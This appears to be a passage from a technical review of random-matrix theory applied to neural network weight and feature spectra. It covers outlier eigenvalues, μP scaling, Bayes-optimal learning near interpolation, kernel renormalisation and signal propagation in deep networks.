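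The number of rank-one terms stays fixed here too, even though the number of examples does not, because in a linear network the backward signal for a given output is the same for every example. The sum over examples therefore collapses into one term per output and step, and the determinant condition applies with S = CT. In simulations of networks with two hidden layers, the bulk again kept its shape while a few outliers emerged and grew, and a larger output scale produced larger outliers.

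These outliers help determine the largest learning rate at which training is stable. That limit is 2 divided by the sharpness, and near a good fit the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel sets the sharpness. In a two-layer linear network, the kernel's eigenvalues are those of X plus |w|²/N, so the top outlier of the weight spectrum gives the largest kernel eigenvalue.

In the example above, the largest kernel eigenvalue after training is 2√(1 + γ²), so η has to stay below 1/√(1 + γ²), or 0.71 for γ = 1. Under μP, γ does not depend on the width, so this limit is the same for all wide networks. The neural-tangent scaling divides the output by √N instead of N, which is equivalent to shrinking γ as 1/√N. A network with γ = 1 at width 100 would have γ = 0.1 at width 10,000. Its largest kernel eigenvalue after training would fall from 2.83 to 2.01, and the limit on η would rise from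 0.71 to almost 1.

The simulations in the proportional limit show the same contrast. Under μP, the time at which the outlier appears, its later growth and the largest stable learning rate vary only weakly with width. Under the neural-tangent scaling they vary strongly, and the widest networks approach lazy training. This helps explain why engineers can tune the learning rate on a small μP model and reuse it for a large one. However, for small γ the largest kernel eigenvalue still depends on width, and the curves for different widths merge only as γ grows.

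### Tasks that reshape the whole bulk

The bulk does not stay fixed on larger tasks. Lauditi and colleagues trained a ResNet18 of width 256 on ImageNet and found that the bulk of a hidden layer shifted toward smaller values while a tail grew beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge. They also trained six-layer language models on 4 billion tokens of web text. The whole spectrum changed in these models, and a constant bulk with a few outliers did not describe it at any width.

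Lauditi and colleagues propose that the number of outputs determines how much of the spectrum training can change. In a linear network, each training step adds one rank-one term per output, so a single step can change every eigenvalue if the task has as many outputs as the layer has units.

| Network | Width | Outputs | Optimiser | Bulk after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 256 to 2048 | 10 | SGD | unchanged |
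| ResNet18 on ImageNet | 256 | 1,000 | Adam | reshaped |
| Language models | 192 to 1536 | about 50,000 | Adam with weight decay | reshaped |

The table fits the proposal, but its rows differ in more than the number of outputs. Adam alone can reshape a bulk, as Kothapalli and colleagues obtained heavy tails with full-batch Adam in a network with a single output. Weight decay shrinks the initial bulk whatever the task. Training the CIFAR-10 network with Adam, or the ImageNet network with SGD, would separate these causes.

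The leftward shift on ImageNet could come from the plot's rescaling of the weights, which is meant to give a random matrix a standard edge. If the scale is computed from the variance of the trained weights, a tail that holds 20% of the sum of squares would move the bulk 20% to the left on the eigenvalue axis, even if the bulk itself had not changed.

### One gradient step with many outputs

To show that many outputs are sufficient to reshape a bulk, Lauditi and colleagues solve a linear network after one gradient step, with unlimited data. Its C outputs, D inputs and N hidden units grow in proportion. For two layers, the first weight matrix becomes

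W = W₀ + (γ/√C) AB

where A is the random N × C readout matrix, B is a random C × D matrix that defines the targets, and γ now includes the learning rate. W₀, A and B are independent, so the difficulty with dependent updates doesn't arise in this first step.

If N is much larger than D and C, the random parts average out and X becomes the identity matrix plus γ²BᵀB/C. The added matrix has a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum of its own. Its rank is at most C, so if C is smaller than D, some eigenvalues of X stay at 1. For γ = 1 the formulas give:

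| Outputs per input, C/D | Eigenvalues that stay at 1 | Range of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 82 to 122 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 2 to 10 |
| 1 | none | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | none | 1.25 to 3.25 |

The spectrum has the familiar bulk and a small group of large eigenvalues when the network has few outputs, but every eigenvalue moves from its original place when there are as many outputs as inputs.

The largest eigenvalue can still agree across widths. To first order, its fractional excess over the infinite-width value is (D/N)[√χ + χ/(γ²(1 + √χ))], where χ = C/D. With γ = 1 and as many outputs as inputs, the largest eigenvalue of a layer ten times as wide as the input is 15% above the limit. Halving γ raises the excess to 30%, so networks whose features change little need much more width before their spectra agree.

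Lauditi and colleagues note that at larger C/D the model's bulk shifts and broadens in a way that resembles trained language models. The resemblance is in shape only, and the model doesn't predict the spectrum of any particular language model. It is trained for a single step, has no nonlinearity and uses random targets that all matter equally, whereas some words are far more frequent than others. Extending the theory beyond the first step would require tracking how the matrices in different layers become correlated, which they leave for later work.

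### When outliers form a bulk of their own

The one-step model belongs to a larger class in which the number of signal directions is proportional to the matrix size. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, calculate the spectrum of a fixed signal matrix plus independent Gaussian noise. For a trained layer, the update is the signal and W₀ is the noise.

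In the simplest case, a fraction ρ of the signal's singular values equal θ and the rest are zero. G(z) then solves a fourth-degree polynomial equation, which gives the whole spectrum. When θ is large enough, the spectrum splits into a noise bulk with a fraction 1 − ρ of the eigenvalues and a signal bulk with the rest.

The signal bulk is broad even though all the signals have the same strength. For a layer with twice as many rows as columns and θ² = 10, the BBP formula gives 11.55 for every outlier. If a fifth of the directions carry signal, the eigenvalues range from about 8.7 to 14.3 in the large-signal approximation of Forner and colleagues, because eigenvalues that would otherwise coincide repel one another. Treating each eigenvalue as a separate outlier would wrongly suggest that the signals differ in strength.

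The threshold rises too. For small ρ, the squared strength at which the two bulks separate is

θ² ≈ √c + (3/2) c^(1/2) (1 + √c)^(2/3) ρ^(1/3), where c = M/N

For c = 0.5, the threshold on θ² is 0.71 + 1.52ρ^(1/3). A signal in 1% of the directions needs θ² of about 1.03, 46% more than a signal in a single direction. Because of the cube root, going from one direction to 1% of them raises the threshold by about as much as going from 1% to 8%. Below the threshold, the signal is part of a single deformed bulk, so counting eigenvalues beyond a gap would not detect it.

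The theory also covers signals of many different strengths. Forner and colleagues consider a full-rank signal whose eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent 2 between 0.1 and 10, and find that the upper part of the noisy spectrum keeps that exponent. A power-law tail can therefore survive a random initialization of ordinary size if the updates produce the tail and are independent of the initial weights. After the first step of real training, the updates depend on the initial weights, so these formulas do not apply directly to a fully trained network.

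### Checking whether the bulk has moved

Before using the fixed-bulk theory, one should compare the trained spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law, using the variance of the weights at initialisation. Refitting the variance can hide growth like that which Aarts and colleagues saw in their transformer. A bulk that has shrunk but kept its shape suggests weight decay, which the theory does not include.

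A second check is to train the same network at two widths. If the theory holds, the number of eigenvalues beyond the edge stays about the same when the width doubles. If that number roughly doubles, the signal occupies a fixed fraction of the directions, and the theory of Forner and colleagues is the better starting point.

A layer can learn even if the bulk of its spectrum does not change. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) describes earlier work that used deviations from random-matrix predictions to distinguish feature learning from lazy training. In a very wide μP network, those deviations may be only a few outliers among thousands of eigenvalues, even when the features change substantially.

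## Deep nonlinear networks with width proportional to input size

A theory that models the trained weights as a random bulk plus a few outliers works only if training changes a small share of a layer's directions. This condition fails when a network is about as wide as its input and learns from about as many examples as it has weights. In that case, as the input dimension d and the number of hidden units k grow together, the number of examples n grows as d², and training can change every direction of the weight matrix. Li and Sompolinsky avoided this difficulty by letting n grow only as fast as the width.

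A kernel method, which fits the labels with features fixed in advance, is not a good substitute here either, because from on the order of d² examples it can learn only the linear part of a target and some of the quadratic part. Barbier and colleagues add that the regime matters in practice, because the recommended number of training tokens for a large language model grows in proportion to its number of weights.

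### A student with the right assumptions

In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) solved the case of one hidden layer, and a second paper extended the theory to any fixed number of layers. A teacher network with independent random weights labels Gaussian inputs, adding noise of variance Δ. The student's weights are sampled from the Bayesian posterior, using the teacher's architecture and the correct noise level and weight prior. Averaging the predictions of many such students gives the Bayes-optimal error, so the theory provides a lower bound on the error of any training method.

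In this matched setting, a sampled student is statistically interchangeable with the teacher, so the typical overlap between student and teacher equals the overlap between two sampled students. This equality removes many order parameters and justifies replica symmetry.

The main assumption is that the outputs of the teacher and several students on the same new input are jointly Gaussian. The Bayes-optimal error ε, excluding label noise, is then the variance of the teacher's output minus K, the covariance between the teacher's and a student's outputs. In a test with 300 inputs, a statistic summarising the joint distribution of the outputs differed from the Gaussian prediction by 1.5% on average.

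### Two ways to learn the teacher

To calculate K, one splits the activation into a linear part, a quadratic part and higher-order parts, using Hermite polynomials with coefficients μ₁, μ₂ and so on. If the readout weights v average zero and have variance 1, the result for one hidden layer is

K = μ₁² + (μ₂²/2)R + ⟨v² g(Q(v))⟩, with g(x) = Σ μ_ℓ² x^ℓ/ℓ! over ℓ ≥ 3

The brackets average over the readout weights. Each term corresponds to a different part of the target:

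- The linear part depends on only d numbers, so d² examples determine it completely.
- The quadratic part depends on the d × d matrix S = Wᵀdiag(v)W/√(kd). R measures how well the student's S matches the teacher's.
- The student can learn the higher parts only by copying individual neurons. Q(v) is the overlap between a student neuron and the teacher neuron it copies, for neurons with readout weight v. The third-order part alone has about d³/6 coefficients, far too many to learn one by one from d² examples.

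Learning S is equivalent to a matrix denoising problem, in which one has to recover S from Y = √x S + Z, where Z is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise. While the student copies no neurons, the signal strength is x = (n/d²)μ₂²/(Δ + ε). The smallest possible error in S is

(1/x) [1 − (4π²/3) ∫ρ(y)³ dy]

where ρ is the eigenvalue density of Y. The prediction therefore depends on the teacher's weights only through the spectrum of S, which is the same for Gaussian weights and for weights of ±1. The formula comes from an HCIZ integral, which *SETOL* also uses.

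For a ReLU network whose hidden layer is much wider than its input, the smallest error in S is 1/(1 + x). With Δ = 0.1, a student that has learned only the linear part has an error of 0.091, which falls to 0.050 at n = d² and 0.024 at n = 4d². The error cannot go below 0.011 this way, because the parts of the activation above quadratic contribute that much. With the activation tanh(2x), which has no quadratic part, the error stays at 0.103 until the student starts to copy the teacher's neurons.

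Barbier and colleagues call this copying "specialisation". It begins above a critical amount of data, starting with the neurons that have large readout weights, because they affect the labels most. In a tanh(2x) network with half as many hidden units as inputs and readout weights of ±1.34 and ±0.45, the neurons with the larger readout weights aligned first. The others aligned at about n = 5d², or ten examples per weight, which reduced the error only slightly. Almost all the neurons align at once if their readout weights are equal, and they align through a continuous sequence of transitions if the readout weights follow a continuous distribution.

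The student can copy the teacher's neurons because the activation and the prior distinguish individual neurons. In a purely quadratic network with Gaussian weights, neither does, so the student can recover S but not the individual neurons.

### Shallow layers first

With two hidden layers, a first-layer neuron affects the output through every neuron in the second layer. The strength of this effect is the neuron's effective readout, the matching entry of W₂ᵀv/√k₂, where k₂ is the width of the second layer. The effective readouts follow a Gaussian distribution even when the readout weights v are all equal, so some first-layer neurons are easier to learn than others.

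Barbier and colleagues treat activations without a quadratic part in this case. They need three sets of order parameters. Q₁ is the overlap for the first layer and depends on the effective readout. Q₂ is the overlap for the second layer and depends on both the readout and the effective readout. The third measures how well the student has learned the product W₂W₁, which it can partly learn without knowing either factor.

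The overlap Q₂ enters K only multiplied by g(Q₁), which is zero if the first layer has not aligned, so the second layer cannot align before the first. In a network with activation tanh(2x), scaled to variance 1, and two hidden layers half as wide as the input, the second layer began to align at about n = 2.8d², nearly four examples per weight. With Gaussian readouts it aligned gradually, starting with the weights that connect the strongest neurons in the two layers. With equal readouts, the overlaps of the second layer and the product matrix jumped together.

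For three or more hidden layers, the number of products like W₂W₁ grows quickly. Barbier and colleagues avoid them by removing the linear part of the activation as well as the quadratic part. Each layer below the last then has a single overlap, and if the readout weights all equal 1,

K = g(Q_L g(Q_{L−1} ⋯ g(Q₁)))

With the cubic activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, g(x) = x³, so small errors in the lower layers compound with depth. If every layer has an overlap of 0.9 with the teacher, the error is 27% of the teacher's variance with one hidden layer, 72% with two and 98% with three.

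In this model, all the layers start to align at the same amount of data, but deeper layers have smaller overlaps afterwards. Barbier and colleagues calculated the curves for up to five hidden layers with a modified tanh. Deeper teachers required more data per layer.

### What training algorithms reach

The error curves describe the best possible student, which ordinary training may not find. To test the curves, Barbier and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weights from the posterior by simulating the motion of a particle. They mostly started the sampler at the teacher's weights, and the results were worse when it started from random weights.

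With one hidden layer and equal readouts, the sampler quickly reached the error of a student that has copied no neurons, then stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with d. Adam got stuck in the same way, and adding weight decay made no qualitative difference. With Gaussian readouts, the experiments were inconclusive about whether training takes exponentially long.

The height of Adam's plateau depends on the activation. Let ε₀ be the error from averaging the predictions of many sampled students, none of which has aligned with the teacher's neurons. Averaging s such students gives an error of (1 + 1/s)ε₀, so a single student has an error of 2ε₀. Adam's error plateaued at 2ε₀ with ReLU, the same as for one sampled student, and close to ε₀ with tanh(2x). When the teacher had 100 hidden units and the ReLU student had 500, Adam matched an average of five samples. The extra width lowered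 the error to near ε₀ but did not help the student align with the teacher's neurons.

With two hidden layers and n = 4d², the sampler stopped in a state with an error of about 0.2, in which only the first layer had aligned. As the network grew, Adam stopped at a higher error of 0.30, which is the error of a student that has learned only the linear part.

### Exact, approximate and conjectured results

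| Network | Status of the formulas |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, activation without a quadratic part | Conjectured exact, with a partial proof for a special case |
| One hidden layer, activation with a quadratic part | Possibly approximate |
| Two hidden layers, activation without a quadratic part | Possibly approximate |
| Three or more hidden layers, activation without linear and quadratic parts | Expected to be exact |

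The theory is doubtful in cases that need a matrix integral. To evaluate the integral, Barbier and colleagues replace the true distribution of S, or of the product W₂W₁, with a simpler one that has the same second moment. The theory can be checked against a rigorous result for a purely quadratic network with Gaussian weights. In that case, it wrongly predicts that neurons align when the hidden layer is narrower than the input. Its free entropy is still within about 1% of the correct value, and numerical error may explain that difference.

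The inputs do not have to be Gaussian. Barbier and colleagues tested the tanh(2x) activation on MNIST digits reduced to 144 pixels, still labelled by a random teacher. The predicted error matched the simulations except when there were few training examples. They suspect that a few very large eigenvalues of the input covariance, which the theory ignores, caused the mismatch.

### The spectrum of an optimal student

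In the matched setting, the weight spectrum can be found without a replica calculation. By Bayes' rule, a student sampled from the posterior has the same weight distribution as the teacher when averaged over teachers and datasets. Since the teacher's weights are independent, every layer of the student has a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum for any amount of data, whether the student is untrained, has learned only S, or has copied every neuron. Thamm and colleagues pointed out that a perfect copy of a random teacher looks random, and here the same is true of every optimal student.

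Specialisation does change the average of many students' weights, provided their neurons are first put in the same order. With a single hidden layer, tanh(2x) and Gaussian weights, the theory treats each weight as a separate signal in Gaussian noise. If all the readouts are equal, the averaged matrix should therefore have a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum whose variance is Q times that of one student. This variance is zero before specialisation and grows afterwards. Comparing two independently trained copies of a network can thus reveal alignment that neither copy's spectrum shows.

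A trained layer whose spectrum has outliers or a heavy tail does not fit this theory. Its weights may have come from an optimiser that does not sample the posterior, or the target may have a structure that independent random weights lack. Both are likely for a network trained by gradient descent on real data. The theory could cover a teacher with correlated weights only if the student's prior contained the same correlations, and then the theorist would have to supply the spectrum rather than predict it.

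### Kernel renormalisation

If the number of examples P grows only as fast as the width N, a less detailed theory covers deep networks with ordinary activations and real data. It extends Li and Sompolinsky's calculation, in which each layer multiplies the kernel by a number. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) derived a similar result for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer and conjectured that it is exact. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues argue in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that neither work gave a convincing argument for more layers.

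Baglioni and colleagues supply an approximation that they call the equivalent Wishart ansatz. It works as follows:

1. Given the kernel of one layer, the inputs to each unit in the next are independent Gaussians with that kernel as their covariance. The next kernel is an average over N such units.
2. In a linear network, this average follows a Wishart distribution, the distribution of XᵀX for a Gaussian matrix X. Along any fixed direction, the new kernel equals its mean multiplied by a random number q with mean 1 and variance 2/N.
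3. They assume that the same holds in a nonlinear network. A network with L hidden layers then has the kernel of an infinitely wide network, multiplied by q₁q₂⋯q_L.

Training changes these L numbers, and a set of equations gives their new values. For N = 200, one q varies by about 10% in an untrained network, and the product of ten q's varies by about 32%. Width effects that are small in one layer can therefore matter in a deep network.

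The predictions agreed well with networks of 200 units per layer trained to classify MNIST digits, with an R² of 0.993 for the training loss and 0.999 for the test error. Baglioni and colleagues also tested networks with up to about ten layers and a thousand examples. The theory deviated from the experiments when depth and the number of examples were both large. Above about five layers, the networks could also get stuck in long-lived states that the theory does not describe.

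With a single factor per layer, the hidden layers in this theory can only rescale the kernel. *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (2024) describes richer versions. With D outputs, each factor becomes a D × D matrix, and in a convolutional network separate factors apply to different parts of the image.

None of these versions predicts a weight spectrum, because the calculation begins by averaging over the weights. With the standard scaling, the bulk of the spectrum should stay Marchenko–Pastur, as in Li and Sompolinsky's linear networks.

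### An outlier passing through random layers

Another approach does predict spectra, but of the features rather than the weights. In *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, Wang, Wu and Fan (2024) consider input data whose covariance matrix has a few outlier eigenvalues, such as images from a few classes, and pass the data through layers with random weights. They prove where the outlier eigenvalues of the feature kernel lie in each layer.

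Let the activation have mean 0 and variance 1 for Gaussian inputs, and let b be its average slope. An outlier at λ in one layer becomes ℓ = b²λ + 1 − b² in the covariance that the next layer samples. The next layer's kernel then has an outlier at

ℓ [1 + γ ∫ t/(ℓ − t) ν(dt)], if γ ∫ t²/(ℓ − t)² ν(dt) < 1

Here γ is the number of examples divided by the width, and ν is the bulk of the previous layer after the same rescaling by b. If the condition fails, the bulk absorbs the outlier, and the outlier does not reappear in later layers.

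One of their examples has 5,000 data points, 15,000 inputs, 15,000 arctan units per layer and signals of strength 2, 1.18 and 1. The formulas give the following outliers, with the squared overlap between eigenvector and true signal in brackets:

| Signal strength | Input data | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.42 (0.90) | 5.68 (0.80) | 5.96 (0.70) |
| 1.18 | 2.97 (0.67) | 3.59 (0.32) | absorbed |
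| 1 | 2.67 (0.50) | absorbed | absorbed |

The surviving eigenvalues grow with depth, but their eigenvectors become less accurate because every layer adds noise and widens the bulk. A large feature outlier in a deep layer therefore does not imply a clean signal. Wider layers preserve the signal through more depth. In a simulation with μP scaling, 50 steps of gradient descent had a stronger effect, and the overlap with the class labels could then increase from layer to layer.

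The proof for deep networks requires independent random weights, so it covers untrained networks. It also requires an activation whose second derivative averages to zero, such as tanh or arctan. With other activations, the kernel can have outliers even when the data contain no signal.

Wang, Wu and Fan also treat two-layer networks whose weights have changed during a few gradient steps, using the rank-one update of Ba and colleagues. The feature spectrum has an outlier only if the signal exceeds the BBP threshold in the weight matrix and the resulting weight outlier is large enough to stand out from the noise in the features. For a square tanh layer and four new examples per hidden unit, the weight spectrum has an outlier once the signal strength exceeds 1, but the spectrum of the features computed on the new data has one only above about 1.17.
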